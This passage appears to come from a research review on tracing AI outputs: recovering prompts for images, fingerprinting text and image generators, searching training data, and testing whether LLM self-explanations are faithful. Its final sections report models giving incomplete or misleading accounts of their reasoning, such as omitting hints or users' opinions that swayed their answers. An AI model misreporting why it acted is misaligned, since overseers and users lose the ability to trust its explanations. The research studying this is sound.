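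| Images | Best older method | Simple baseline | PromptEvolver | People who chose PromptEvolver over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexica (AI-generated) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 62.9% |
| MS-COCO | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 55.2% |
| CelebA | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 43.8% |
| Flickr8K | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 56.6% |
| LAION-400M | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 53.8% |

The baseline trails the best older method on CLIP in three collections, but it leads in every collection on the other two measures in the main comparison. The older methods were designed for other image generators, so their scores depend on more than the quality of their prompts.

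The evolutionary search improved the CLIP score for 455 of 500 images, but people noticed much less difference, preferring its images in 54.5% of 956 comparisons. Without Lexica, the figure is 52.3%, which could easily arise by chance if people had no preference.

Part of the improvement in CLIP score comes from the search optimizing for CLIP. On DreamSim, a measure trained to agree with human judgments, the CLIP-guided version scored 0.01 below the baseline in all five collections. When DreamSim guided the search, PromptEvolver scored 0.01 to 0.02 above the baseline. The choice of similarity measure therefore affects both which prompt the program returns and how good that prompt appears.

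The search can also miss a detail that would stand out to a person. One target image shows a man with an untied bow tie. The recovered prompt includes a black tuxedo but no bow tie, and the generator added a neatly tied one. No prompt in the search described the target's bow tie as untied. Buchnick and colleagues suggest that such models are biased toward how things usually look.

### Prompts for photographs

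PromptEvolver scored about as well on photographs, which never had prompts, as on AI-generated images. Its average CLIP similarity was 0.83 for the photographs in MS-COCO and 0.82 for those in Flickr8K, compared with 0.82 for the AI-generated images from Lexica. Treating a score of 0.8 as evidence that a picture came from a prompt would therefore misclassify many photographs.

The recovered prompts also look authentic. For a photograph of a skip lorry on a building site, taken with a camera and not generated from any prompt, the program wrote a prompt that names the make of the lorry and the hire company, gives the number plate and describes a low-angle shot. The company name came from the sign painted on the lorry, and the photographer had chosen the angle, but a reader who saw the prompt beside the picture might easily believe that someone had typed it.

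Finding a prompt that closely reproduces a picture does not prove that the picture came from a prompt, so photographs would be a useful control. If a method scores a known photograph as highly as a suspected AI image, its score is not evidence that the suspected image had a prompt.

### With the model's weights, or with only the image

More access to the generator does not remove this problem. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *EDITOR*, use the generator's weights, its gradients and its intermediate outputs. Their program starts with a caption and converts it into the numerical representation c that the generator receives from its text encoder. It then adjusts c to reduce the difference between the generated image and the target x:

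c* = argmin_c L(D(R(c, n)), x)

R is the denoising process, which starts from fixed noise n. D turns the result into pixels. L is the average squared difference between the two images. A second model then translates c* into words.

Older methods that use gradients choose individual tokens directly and often produce gibberish. Perplexity, one measure of this, is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. On MS-COCO, EDITOR's prompts had an average perplexity of 81, against about 11,000 for an older method called PH2P. Images generated from the two methods' prompts were about equally similar to the targets, with CLIP similarities of 0.796 for EDITOR and 0.789 for PH2P. By that measure, near-nonsense can reproduce a picture about as well as a readable sentence. Readability makes a prompt more plausible but not more likely to be the one someone used.

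Li and colleagues also compared the recovered prompts with reference texts using BERTScore. EDITOR scored 0.908 on MS-COCO, where the references are captions that people wrote for photographs, and 0.823 on DiffusionDB, where they are prompts that people typed into an image generator. EDITOR starts with a caption, and the prompts it recovers are closer to captions than to users' prompts.

The program in *PROVE* needs only the image. A vision-language model describes the picture and lists its objects, and a detector locates them. The vision-language model then describes each region separately, and the software splits these descriptions into short claims. It checks each claim c against its region r by comparing it with the plain label l for the object:

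E(c) = sim(r, c) − sim(r, l)

Here sim is CLIP's similarity between an image and a text. If the label is "dog", for example, the claim might be "wet dog". The program keeps the claim if E(c) is at least −δ, where δ is a small allowance for CLIP's tendency to give longer descriptions lower scores. Because CLIP is poor at counting and spatial relations, the program gets the number and positions of objects from the detector. It then joins everything into one prompt.

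This check can remove details that the vision-language model invented, but not details that are in the image and that the user never asked for, like the layers of the bracelet. The program also leaves out artists' names by design, which may discourage copying but means it can never recover a prompt that asked for a particular artist's style.

*PROVE* reports better scores than seven other methods on photographs from two collections, but it did not lead outright on any image measure for AI-generated images. Those images were made from known Lexica prompts, so the recovered prompts could also be compared with the originals. Their average embedding similarity was 0.47 for images from one generator and 0.49 for the other. Asking a vision-language model to describe the image did almost as well, with 0.47 for both. Checking the claims made the descriptions match photographs better but brought them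 hardly any closer to what users had typed.

### People guessing prompts

A person may try to guess the prompt for an AI-generated picture just by looking at it. Trinh, Spracklen and colleagues (2024), in *Promptly Yours?*, asked 230 people to do this with images from four generators. Some prompts came from a website where people share them. The researchers built each of the others by combining one of five subjects, such as a cat or an astronaut, with up to five style words or phrases, such as "pixel art".

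People did fairly well when they could choose the subject and style from a list, with median scores of about 1.4 to 1.5 out of 2. Writing a prompt themselves was harder. To judge these guesses, the researchers made two images from each of 100 known prompts and used the average similarity between the paired images as the threshold for success. Most guesses fell below it when similarity was measured with CLIP. This threshold is demanding because about half the pairs made from a single prompt would also fall below it. People who had studied or worked in art had no clear advantage.

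Trinh, Seidenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt and Circumstances*, appear to analyse the same survey, since the dates and the numbers of people and responses match. Their test allows for the generator's randomness. For each guess, they made 200 images from the original prompt and 50 from the guessed one, and calculated similarity scores for both sets. They then compared the two sets of scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

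D = maxₛ |F₁(s) − F₂(s)|

F₁(s) and F₂(s) are the shares of scores at or below s in each set. A guess counts as a hit if the gap is not statistically significant at the 5% level. If each image contributes one score, the gap must be less than about 21 percentage points. The original prompt should pass this test about 95% of the time.

| Similarity measure | Hits, constructed prompts | Hits, prompts from the website |
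|---|---|---|
| Image hash | 53.3% | 53.7% |
| LPIPS | 22.9% | 9.8% |
| CLIP (smaller model) | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| CLIP (larger model) | 7.1% | 7.2% |

The image hash reduces a picture to a short code for its rough visual layout, and LPIPS uses a neural network to compare visual features. People guessed the prompt about half the time judging by the hash, but about one time in fourteen judging by CLIP. The 2026 paper gives good reasons to distrust the hash, which captures only shallow features and can produce false matches. Its abstract is also more cautious, describing the similarity as moderate, while the 2024 abstract says that people can infer prompts and generate similar images "with high accuracy".

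Participants often named the subject correctly but missed the style words. One described an image as "man dressed in steampunk in a steampunk factory", leaving out the medium, lighting and mood. To fill such gaps, the researchers had GPT-4 merge each person's guess with the output of CLIP Interrogator, a program that suggests prompts for images. For the constructed prompts, merging raised the hit rate on the image hash from 53.3% to 60.6% but lowered it on LPIPS from 22.9% to 18.6% and on the smaller CLIP model from 7.3% to 5.9%. Both tools are now dated, so a current vision-language model might help more.

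These participants had one attempt at each image and did not see what their prompt would produce. In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?* (2025), 20 people each tried to recreate ten target images, with ten attempts per image. They saw each result and could revise the prompt. Their images became significantly more similar to the targets, by both their own judgment and the similarity measures. In *ArtWhisperer*, Vodrahalli and Zou turned the same task into an online game and recorded more than 50,000 attempts, most of them from players who kept revising.

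Revising a prompt in this way resembles PromptEvolver's search, with a person in place of the vision-language model. Both favor details that the original prompt may not have contained.

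## Identifying the model, its design and its training data

The regeneration test requires a generator, but someone who finds the "motorway" summary on a website may not know which model wrote it, and a prompt that reproduces the text on one model may fail on another. The output can help identify the model, because language models differ in wording and image generators leave faint patterns in the pixels. A fingerprint is a statistical regularity of this kind that reveals which model produced an output.

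### Fingerprints in text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 responses from each model, using 10,000 to train a classifier and 1,000 to test it. The classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of the test responses, compared with 20% for guessing.

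To find out what gave the models away, they altered the responses and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| Version of the responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed, words shuffled | 88.9% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed, letters shuffled | 39.1% |
| Formatting kept, all words replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
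| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Classifiers can identify the model behind most responses from word choice alone, since shuffling the words lowers accuracy by only a few points. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "such as", for example, while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". The results for paraphrase and translation are easy to overrate, because each classifier was trained on text rewritten in the same way as the test text. An investigator usually doesn't know whether anyone rewrote a text, let alone how.

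The fingerprint also depends on the task. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, compared eight models from different families on 799 prompts, using a simple classifier that combined layout, grammar, word frequencies and embeddings. It identified the correct model 81.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. In one experiment, they trained the classifier on three collections of prompts and tested it on a fourth, which contained five kinds of task. Accuracy was 95.3% on arguments and advice and 87.8% on creative writing, but 35.9% on rewriting a given text and 39.4% on combining given sources, two tasks that leave a model little freedom over content and structure.

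The 97.1% figure is the wrong one for the "motorway" summary, because summarising a news report is much closer to rewriting than to creative writing. The summary is probably also short. Accuracy fell to 55.9% when Modarres and colleagues had responses paraphrased in full and then stripped of formatting, capitals, punctuation and their opening and closing words. With only 50 words of such text, accuracy was about 22% for the beginning or middle of a response and 27% for the end.

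Fingerprints reveal much less about the settings than about the model. Sun and colleagues tried to use a classifier to tell apart responses that one Llama model produced at five temperatures. It was right 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It did little better than chance at telling apart two ways of sampling from the same model.

### Telling close relatives apart

Many candidate models are versions of one another. When the candidates were four sizes of Qwen2.5, Sun and colleagues' classifier picked the right one 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Developers also make small models by distillation, which trains a "student" to imitate a larger "teacher". Modarres and colleagues could still tell student from teacher in all three pairs they tested. Accuracy was 74.6% for a Llama pair, 77.9% for Gemma and 99.6% for Mistral, against 50% for guessing. For six pairs of ordinary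 Llama models, accuracy ranged from 61.4% to 72.1%.

They looked for the limit of this resolution with LoRA, a method that adapts a model by adding a small trained update to its weights. They trained the update once and then varied its strength α:

W_α = W₀ + αΔW

W₀ is the original weights, ΔW is the update, and α is the strength of the update. As α rose from 0 to 1, the adapted model became steadily easier to tell from the original, but two Llama versions at neighbouring strengths were almost indistinguishable. An investigator may therefore be able to tell that a text came from an adapted Llama model, but not which adaptation produced it.

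*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) shows that models can have different fingerprints even when their training data is the same. The researchers trained three models of identical design on the same 100 billion tokens, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. A classifier trained on a million texts from each model identified the source of a text 46.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When only the starting weights differed, its accuracy was 39.9%. The order of the data affected word frequencies more than the starting weights did. Three copies of one model were also correctly identified 40.3% of the time after fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on the same examples in different orders.

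These effects are real but small. If the errors at 46.1% accuracy divide evenly between the two wrong models, classifying one text gives odds of only about 1.7 to 1 for the chosen model over each of the others. The differences also shrank as training continued from 10 billion to a trillion tokens. Still, the experiment shows that two models with different fingerprints may have learned from exactly the same data.

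### From a caption to a picture

The traces that identify which model wrote a prompt mostly disappear when an image generator turns the prompt into a picture. Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o caption the same 10,000 images. A text classifier identified the captioning model more than 99% of the time. The team then gave the captions to an image generator, FLUX.1-schnell, and trained an image classifier to identify the captioning model from the new pictures. This classifier was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

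The gap comes less from prose style than from the details each captioning model mentions, such as lighting or camera angle, which the image generator does not reliably reproduce. When Tao and colleagues reduced each caption to keywords, a classifier still identified the captioning model 92.9% of the time from the keywords, but only 43.2% of the time from the pictures made with those keywords.

A classifier's accuracy gives only a minimum for how much information about the source survives, so a better classifier might do better. But the same kind of image classifier could tell three collections of ordinary photographs apart 76.7% of the time, which suggests that the generated pictures contain less evidence of their source. For now, a picture provides little evidence of which language model wrote its prompt. The classifier also had only three possible answers, so it would have attributed a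 caption written by a person to one of the three models.

### Fingerprints in pixels

The image generator itself leaves a much clearer trace. Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, cut each image into patches of 64 by 64 pixels. A small neural network f gives every patch pᵢ a score for each candidate generator k, and the software chooses the candidate with the highest weighted total:

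k* = argmaxₖ Σᵢ wᵢ f(pᵢ)ₖ

The weights wᵢ correct for overlap at the edges, so that every pixel counts equally. With 750 training images per generator, the method identified the source of 98.9% of images from 25 generators given the same captions, compared with 62.0% for the best older method. On a second collection of images from 27 generators, including closed ones, accuracy was 95.0%. The patches are so small that they often show only sky or skin, so the method must rely more on fine texture than on what the picture depicts.

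Training a network to identify which generator made an image requires only images from known generators, not access to the generators themselves. Adding another generator takes little computation because the software can keep most of the network and refit its last layer. When Livne and colleagues added ten generators to a network trained on 17, it identified 85.1% of images from the new ones, while accuracy on the old ones fell from 95.8% to 93.3%.

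Compression destroys fine texture, and most pictures on the web have been compressed. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) reports that ordinary processing such as JPEG compression degrades training-free attribution methods, even when they do well on clean images. Livne and colleagues included compressed, blurred and resized copies of images in their network's training data. This lowered accuracy on clean images by less than a point, and accuracy on damaged images fell gradually as the damage increased. Heavy blur was the hardest case.

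### Attribution by reconstruction

Attribution by reconstruction identifies an image's source by finding which candidate generator can best reproduce it. This provides evidence that a person can inspect, whereas a fingerprint classifier identifies a source without showing why.

Albright and McCloskey (2019), in *Source Generator Attribution via Inversion*, worked with generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators of the time. A GAN turns a list of random numbers, z, directly into an image. For each candidate generator Gⱼ, their program looks for the z that comes closest to the image I, by minimising

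Lⱼ(z) = (1/n) ‖I − Gⱼ(z)‖²

where n is the number of values in the image. It starts from a random z, uses the generator's gradients to reduce the error step by step, and repeats this from several starting points. It then attributes the image to the generator with the smallest error.

This can work because each generator can make only a tiny share of all possible images. One of the GANs turns 512 numbers into more than three million, and even two generators that differ only in their random starting weights are very unlikely to cover exactly the same images. On 1,500 smaller pictures of faces from three GANs, the program was right for 95% of images from one and 100% from the other two. The errors came from searches that failed to find a good z for the true generator.

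However, the wrong generator can also produce a close copy. In a test on handwritten digits, a generator trained only on even digits produced a good copy of a 9. Albright and McCloskey also cite work showing that generators with random, untrained weights can produce blurry versions of real photographs. A small error is therefore weak evidence unless the other candidates' errors are clearly larger. If the true source is missing, the program still selects the candidate with the smallest error. An analyst could reject poor copies, but it is hard to set a cutoff because even a successful reconstruction can differ visibly from the original, as in one where the lips were slightly more closed.

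The method needs every candidate's weights, so it is not black-box. The same applies to most of its successors. *Alteration-free and Model-agnostic Origin Attribution of Generated Images* (2023) also works back to an input, but it tests one model at a time, by checking whether the model reconstructs the image with less error than it does images from elsewhere. Other methods need only the autoencoder, the part of a diffusion model that converts between pixels and a compressed form of the image. One of them, AEDR, identified which of two generators had made an image 95.1% of the time. On a rebuilt version of the same test, Livne and colleagues reached 99.5% from the images alone. Access to the internals did not make attribution more accurate here, though it does give an analyst a reconstruction to look at.

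#### Resynthesis through the front door

A generator that accepts prompts can take part in a reconstruction without revealing its weights. *Regeneration Based Training-free Attribution of Fake Images Generated by Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) infers a prompt from the image, has each candidate generate a set of pictures from it, and ranks the candidates by similarity. Bongini, Molinari and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Source Attribution of AI-generated Images via Resynthesis*, simplified this to one picture per candidate. ChatGPT describes the image in at most 200 characters, each candidate generates a picture from that description, and the software attributes the image to the candidate whose picture is closest:

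j* = argminⱼ d(E(sⱼ(p)), E(I))

Here p is the description, sⱼ(p) is candidate j's picture, E is CLIP's numerical representation and d is the distance between two such representations.

Bongini and colleagues' resynthesis method identified the correct generator for 66% of 100 portraits from ten generators, several of them commercial, where guessing would give 10%. A classifier trained on many examples reached 97% on the same portraits, but resynthesis did better than trained methods when ten or fewer examples per generator were available. JPEG compression lowered the accuracy of resynthesis to 53%. The researchers assume that the source is one of the candidate generators, and the method always returns one of them.

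*Representation and Reference Selection in Training-Free Synthetic Image Attribution*, a later study by Li, Bongini and colleagues (2026), suggests that resynthesis works for some reason other than the true generator drawing the most similar picture when given the right description. The study used the same collection of portraits and compared images at different layers of CLIP, which has 24. The last layers mostly represent what the image shows, while the middle ones keep more of the generator's traces.

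| Reference pictures, one per generator | Last layer | Middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits regenerated from the description | 57.1% | 86.7% |
| Other portraits by the same generator | 26.7% | 89.1% |

In the middle layer, regenerating the portrait worked slightly less well than using any portrait by the same generator. With more varied subjects, regeneration helped when there were only one or two reference pictures per generator. With four or more, ready-made pictures of the same broad kind, such as animals or buildings, gave better results. With 100 of these per generator, accuracy was 95.7%.

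Resynthesis therefore seems to work largely by detecting a fingerprint. The description helps by keeping the subject constant, so that the difference between a face and a vehicle does not outweigh the difference between two generators.

#### Retrosynthesis with the platform's help

Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics*, recover the input by arranging for it to be recoverable. Their method is for services that turn one image into another, such as a sketch into a building. Before generation, an encoder E makes small changes to the customer's image that are hard to see. A decoder D, trained together with the encoder, can later recover the customer's image from the output. To check a disputed picture Q, the platform decodes it, runs the result through the encoder and generator again, and measures the average difference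 from Q:

error = ‖G(E(D(Q))) − Q‖₁

The method attributes the picture to the platform if the error is at most 20. In the tests, errors ranged from 2.65 to 13.28 for the platform's own pictures and from 33 to 87 for real images and another model's output. The method classified every picture correctly, but Lin and colleagues had chosen the threshold after seeing these errors. The generators, Pix2Pix and CycleGAN, are also old and small.

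A customer who disputes an image can see the recovered sketch, which is better evidence than a bare label. But the method works only on pictures whose input the platform encoded before generating them. Training the encoder also normally requires passing gradients through the generator, so the method suits platforms rather than outside investigators. It tests for only one source, the platform itself, and can reject pictures from anywhere else. A rejection does not quite rule out the generator's involvement, though, because the same generator could have run without the encoder.

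### When the true source is not on the list

Most of these methods choose from a closed set of candidates, and their published accuracy applies only when the true source is in that set. To test what happens when it isn't, Sun and colleagues added a sixth model, Phi-4, trained classifiers on five models at a time, and gave each classifier text from the model left out. When that model was Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of the responses to ChatGPT rather than dividing them evenly among the five.

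Suppose an investigator uses such a classifier on 1,000 texts, of which 180 come from each of the five candidates and 100 from Grok. If the classifier is 97% accurate on its own candidates and spreads its errors evenly, it will label about 263 texts as ChatGPT's, including 83 from Grok. About a third of those labels will be wrong.

Software that identifies generators can be allowed to answer "none of these" when its confidence is low. Livne and colleagues trained their network on 17 generators and tested it on those and ten others. It scored 0.875 on average over five ways of dividing up the generators, using a measure that combines naming known sources correctly with rejecting unknown ones, where 1 is perfect. The results were weakest for fine-tuned versions of known models, because the network assigned them with high confidence to a related model from its training set and so did not reject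 them.

Comparing images with references, without training, worked less well. Li and colleagues removed each of ten generators in turn and checked whether images from the missing one had lower similarity scores than images from the other nine. In pairs with one image of each kind, the missing generator's image had the lower score 74% of the time with ready-made pictures of the same subject and 69% with resynthesis, where chance is 50%. On the combined measure, the two approaches scored 0.66 and 0.59, though on a different collection of images from the one Livne and colleagues used.

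Finding that a sample came from none of the candidate models does not identify the model that made it. In *One for All*, Fei, Dai and colleagues point out that most methods cannot check whether an image came from a specific model that was not included in their training. An investigator who suspects a particular model can collect samples from it, add it to the candidates and repeat the analysis. Outside investigators cannot do this if only the company that owns the model can query it.

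A closed set also excludes people. The text classifiers above learned only from models' output, so they would attribute a human editor's summary of the news report to a model. The image studies generally assume that the picture is synthetic.

### Inferring the generator's design

Model parsing tries to predict how a generator works instead of picking it from a list of named generators. Asnani and colleagues defined the task as estimating 37 facts about a generator from one of its images, and *Tracing Hyperparameter Dependencies for Model Parsing via Learnable Graph Pooling Network* (Guo, Asnani and colleagues, 2023) built on their work. Eighteen of the 37 facts are yes-or-no features of the architecture, such as whether it uses a certain kind of normalisation. Nine are numbers, such as how many layers and parameters it has. The other ten concern its loss functions, the measures of error that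 training tries to reduce.

Guo and colleagues trained their system on images from 140 generators whose designs they knew, along with real images. The system first analyses the image at full resolution, because the usual practice of shrinking it would discard the fine traces that a generator leaves. It then makes a separate set of features for each of the 37 facts and adjusts them to take account of one another. To decide which facts are related, Guo and colleagues counted how often they occur together in the 140 generators:

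P(Lⱼ | Lᵢ) = the share of generators with feature Lᵢ that also have feature Lⱼ

The system links two facts when this share is high enough. For example, generators with more layers usually have more parameters, but generators rarely use L1 and L2, two common measures of pixel error, together. The system passes information along the links and then gives an answer for every fact. Guo and colleagues report better results than the earlier method by Asnani and colleagues, which did not link the facts.

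Beating an earlier method does not show how much of a generator's design is visible in an image, because the system also relies on the links it has learned between design features. If it has learned that L1 and L2 are rarely used together, it will be biased against predicting both for a new generator that does use them. Guessing can also score well without using the image. If 126 of the 140 generators shared a feature, always answering "yes" would be right for 90% of them. A fair test therefore compares the system's accuracy on each feature with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

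A test of a system that predicts a generator's design also has to leave whole families of generators out of the training data. Otherwise the system may recognise a known generator's fingerprint and look up its design, which amounts to attributing the image to a known model. Guo and colleagues intend their system to work on unseen generators. One proposed use is to compare the designs predicted from two images to decide whether the same unknown generator made both. This is less demanding than predicting the design correctly, since two predictions can match even when both are wrong.

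The closed set now consists of features rather than names. A generator that uses a kind of loss function outside the ten would still get ten answers, none of which could describe that loss function.

### Looking for the training data

Fingerprints give some clues about training data, because a model can acquire one from the text it learns to imitate. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same conversations written by ChatGPT. A classifier could tell the two apart 96.5% of the time before the fine-tuning and 59.8% afterwards, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When they instead fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen model, one on responses from Llama and the other on responses from Gemma, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

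Grok may have resembled ChatGPT because its developer trained it on ChatGPT's output, but the result has other possible explanations. The classifier had to choose one of five models, and ChatGPT may have been the closest match. Both companies could also have used similar web pages or asked human writers for a similar style.

A more direct approach is to search the training data for the words of the output. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for its OLMo models, whose training data is public. It starts at each token of a response and finds the longest passage from there that appears word for word in the data. It can search trillions of tokens quickly because it uses an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically like a dictionary. It keeps the long and unusual passages, since a phrase like "at the end of the" would match a huge number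 of documents, and shows the user the documents that contain them, most relevant first. It does not need the model's weights or activations.

OLMoTrace needs the training data, which the companies behind most leading models keep secret. A match shows only that the training data contains the same words, and OLMoTrace's developers warn against reading it as the cause of an output. For example, the phrase "further skeletal remains" in the "motorway" summary was also in the report that the user supplied, so the model could have copied it from there. If an old news article in the training data contained the same phrase, the tool would display that article, and a reader might credit the wrong source.

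A document can also influence the output without matching its wording. A model may have learned that the M54 is a motorway from hundreds of pages, none of which words it as the summary does. Showing that a document influenced the output would require retraining the model without it and checking whether the output changed, which is far too expensive to do for each document. Even retraining could miss an influence if another page contained the same fact, just as deleting one of two sentences about the closed road left the answer unchanged.

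OLMoTrace searches for matches in a single collection of documents. It could still find matches for text written by another company's model or by a person, because common phrases and famous quotations appear in any large collection of web pages. A list of matches is therefore not evidence that an OLMo model wrote the text.

*SurrogateSHAP* (2026) addresses the related question of how much credit each contributor of an image generator's training data deserves. The Shapley value can divide credit among contributors in the same way as among words of a prompt. Let v(C) be the quality of a model trained only on the data from a group C of contributors. Calculating the Shapley value exactly would require training a separate model for every possible group, so a practical method needs a surrogate for v that takes less computation.

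Such scores give information about influence that text matching cannot, but only about influence on whatever v measures. If v is the average quality of many images, a photographer's score does not show how much their work affected one particular picture.

Calculating Shapley scores requires a list of who contributed what, and usually only the developer has one. Because the scores add up to the whole improvement over the baseline, there is no remainder that might reveal a missing contributor. If a developer collected an illustrator's work from the web without recording it and used it in every version of the model, the work's effect would be part of the baseline and the illustrator would receive no credit.

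## Explanations in words, from the model and from observers

Someone who still has access to the chat that produced the "motorway" summary can ask the model why it used that word. The reply might be that "motorway" is clearer to readers who do not know British roads. Such a reply is a self-explanation, a model's own verbal account of its output.

The model writes this account in the same way as it wrote the summary, one token at a time. If x is the original request with the news report, y is the summary and q is the question "why?", the explanation e is a draw from

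P(e | x, y, q)

By the time the model explains why it wrote "motorway", the calculation that led to the word is over. Some trace of it may remain in the model's internal representation of the conversation, and the explanation may draw on that trace. But the model has also learned from many texts how people justify their choice of words, and it could give the same reason for a summary that a person had written and pasted into the chat. The wording of the explanation does not show whether it draws on the trace or only on these learned justifications.

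Researchers call an explanation that follows the answer "post-hoc". A user can also ask for the reasons first, through chain-of-thought prompting. The model then writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the stated reasons can influence the answer, though they can still leave out something that mattered.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit factors that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite factors that did not. In its example, a model compares two applicants for a nursing job and favours a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man by 74% to 26%. An explanation that cites only her problem-solving skills would be incomplete if her sex also affected the choice, and unsound if her skills did not affect it.

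### The prediction test

An explanation that identifies what a model's answer depends on should help people predict its other answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measurement. An observer sees a question, the model's answer and a second, similar question, and predicts how the model will answer the second one. The observer does this once without the model's explanation and once with it. The score is

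normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is the accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the normalised gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. This is the net share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions described a real person from a dataset and asked for a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. For most datasets, the second question in each pair came from another real record that differed in at most two features, which avoided the unnatural inputs that deleting words can create. Five language models, including some of the 18, served as observers.

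Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (normalised gains of 11% to 37%). Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no consistent difference among the closed models. The gains varied by subject, from an average of 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, though some of the observers might have been wrong without them too. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved and killed the men. An observer who believed the stated principle would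 have predicted that it would continue straight again.

The wider pattern does not support reading this as an attempt to hide a bias. On the income questions, observers were misled more often when the second person had a different level of education or occupation, while differences in sex, race or age barely changed the rate. Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% from the explanations.

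### Stronger observers and stranger behaviour

The gain depends on what the observer could already predict. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used yes-or-no questions about general knowledge and found that explanations helped both human and language-model observers. Post-hoc explanations produced an average gain of 0.315 for a weaker observer model and 0.156 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve.

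Part of the weaker model's gain may come from answering more often when given explanations. On one set of follow-up questions, its accuracy without explanations was 0.405, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, probably because it gave no prediction for many of them. The gains also depended on how Hong and Roth produced the follow-up questions, for instance by replacing a key term or by changing "all" to "some".

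Self-explanations did not help at all in a test on more unusual behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising outputs, mostly from real users' prompts, and had an AI agent investigate each one by editing the prompt and rerunning it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 runs. The parameter names had evidently misled the model, since the error appeared in only one run of 30 when the agent renamed them "a" and "b". It persisted in 73% of runs when a comment in the program explained what the parameters did.

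Karvonen and colleagues then gave observer models the original conversation and asked them to predict which edits would change the behaviour. Adding a self-explanation from Qwen3-8B or the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not improve any of the five observers' predictions. Training the two Qwen models on the agent's findings made their explanations more specific. This helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the details the models stated confidently were often wrong.

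The same models often gave incomplete explanations when the researchers knew what had caused an answer. The researchers added hints to exam questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and selected cases where the hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B attributed its answer to the hint in 9% of these cases, and the larger model did so in 38%. When the hint was the user's own opinion about a moral dispute, the figures were 1% and 0%.

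Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference from the positive result may come from the tasks. A patient's record has few features, so an explanation that names the important ones covers many possible follow-up questions. A long conversation has far more possible causes. The choice of "motorway" in a summary is closer to the long conversation, although the researchers deliberately chose surprising behaviour, which may be harder than usual for a model to explain.

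### Checking a stated reason

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *From Plausible to Actionable*, calling self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful". They argue that a model has no access to the process that generated its answer, that asking for an explanation may change the answer, and that models tend to produce what users want to hear. They also doubt tests that perturb the input, because the answer may vary from run to run, depend on a trivial detail such as a comma, or come from the model's memory.

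The paper offers reasons for doubt rather than measurements, and it sets prediction tests aside in a footnote. These reasons are compatible with the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured, since an explanation can help an observer even if the model has no access to its own calculations. The criticisms of input changes are useful because a good experiment can control for some of them.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) reports an experiment on multiple-choice questions about films and people. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to decide which of two films had the director who died later, given six options with a short profile of each. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, saying that the latter's profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi removed that objection by adding a false year of death, taken from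 another film's profile, and asked again. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*.

Any edit to that profile might have caused the switch, so Rastogi also tried an unrelated sentence of similar length in the same place, and tried both sentences on an option the model had not mentioned. The software always took the most probable token, and repeating the unedited question never changed the answer. The table counts the cases in which only one of two edits moved the choice to the edited option. The p-values are adjusted for twelve comparisons.

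| Edits compared | Four options | p | Six options | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact vs unrelated sentence, rejected option | 25 vs 7 | 0.02 | 32 vs 15 | 0.15 |
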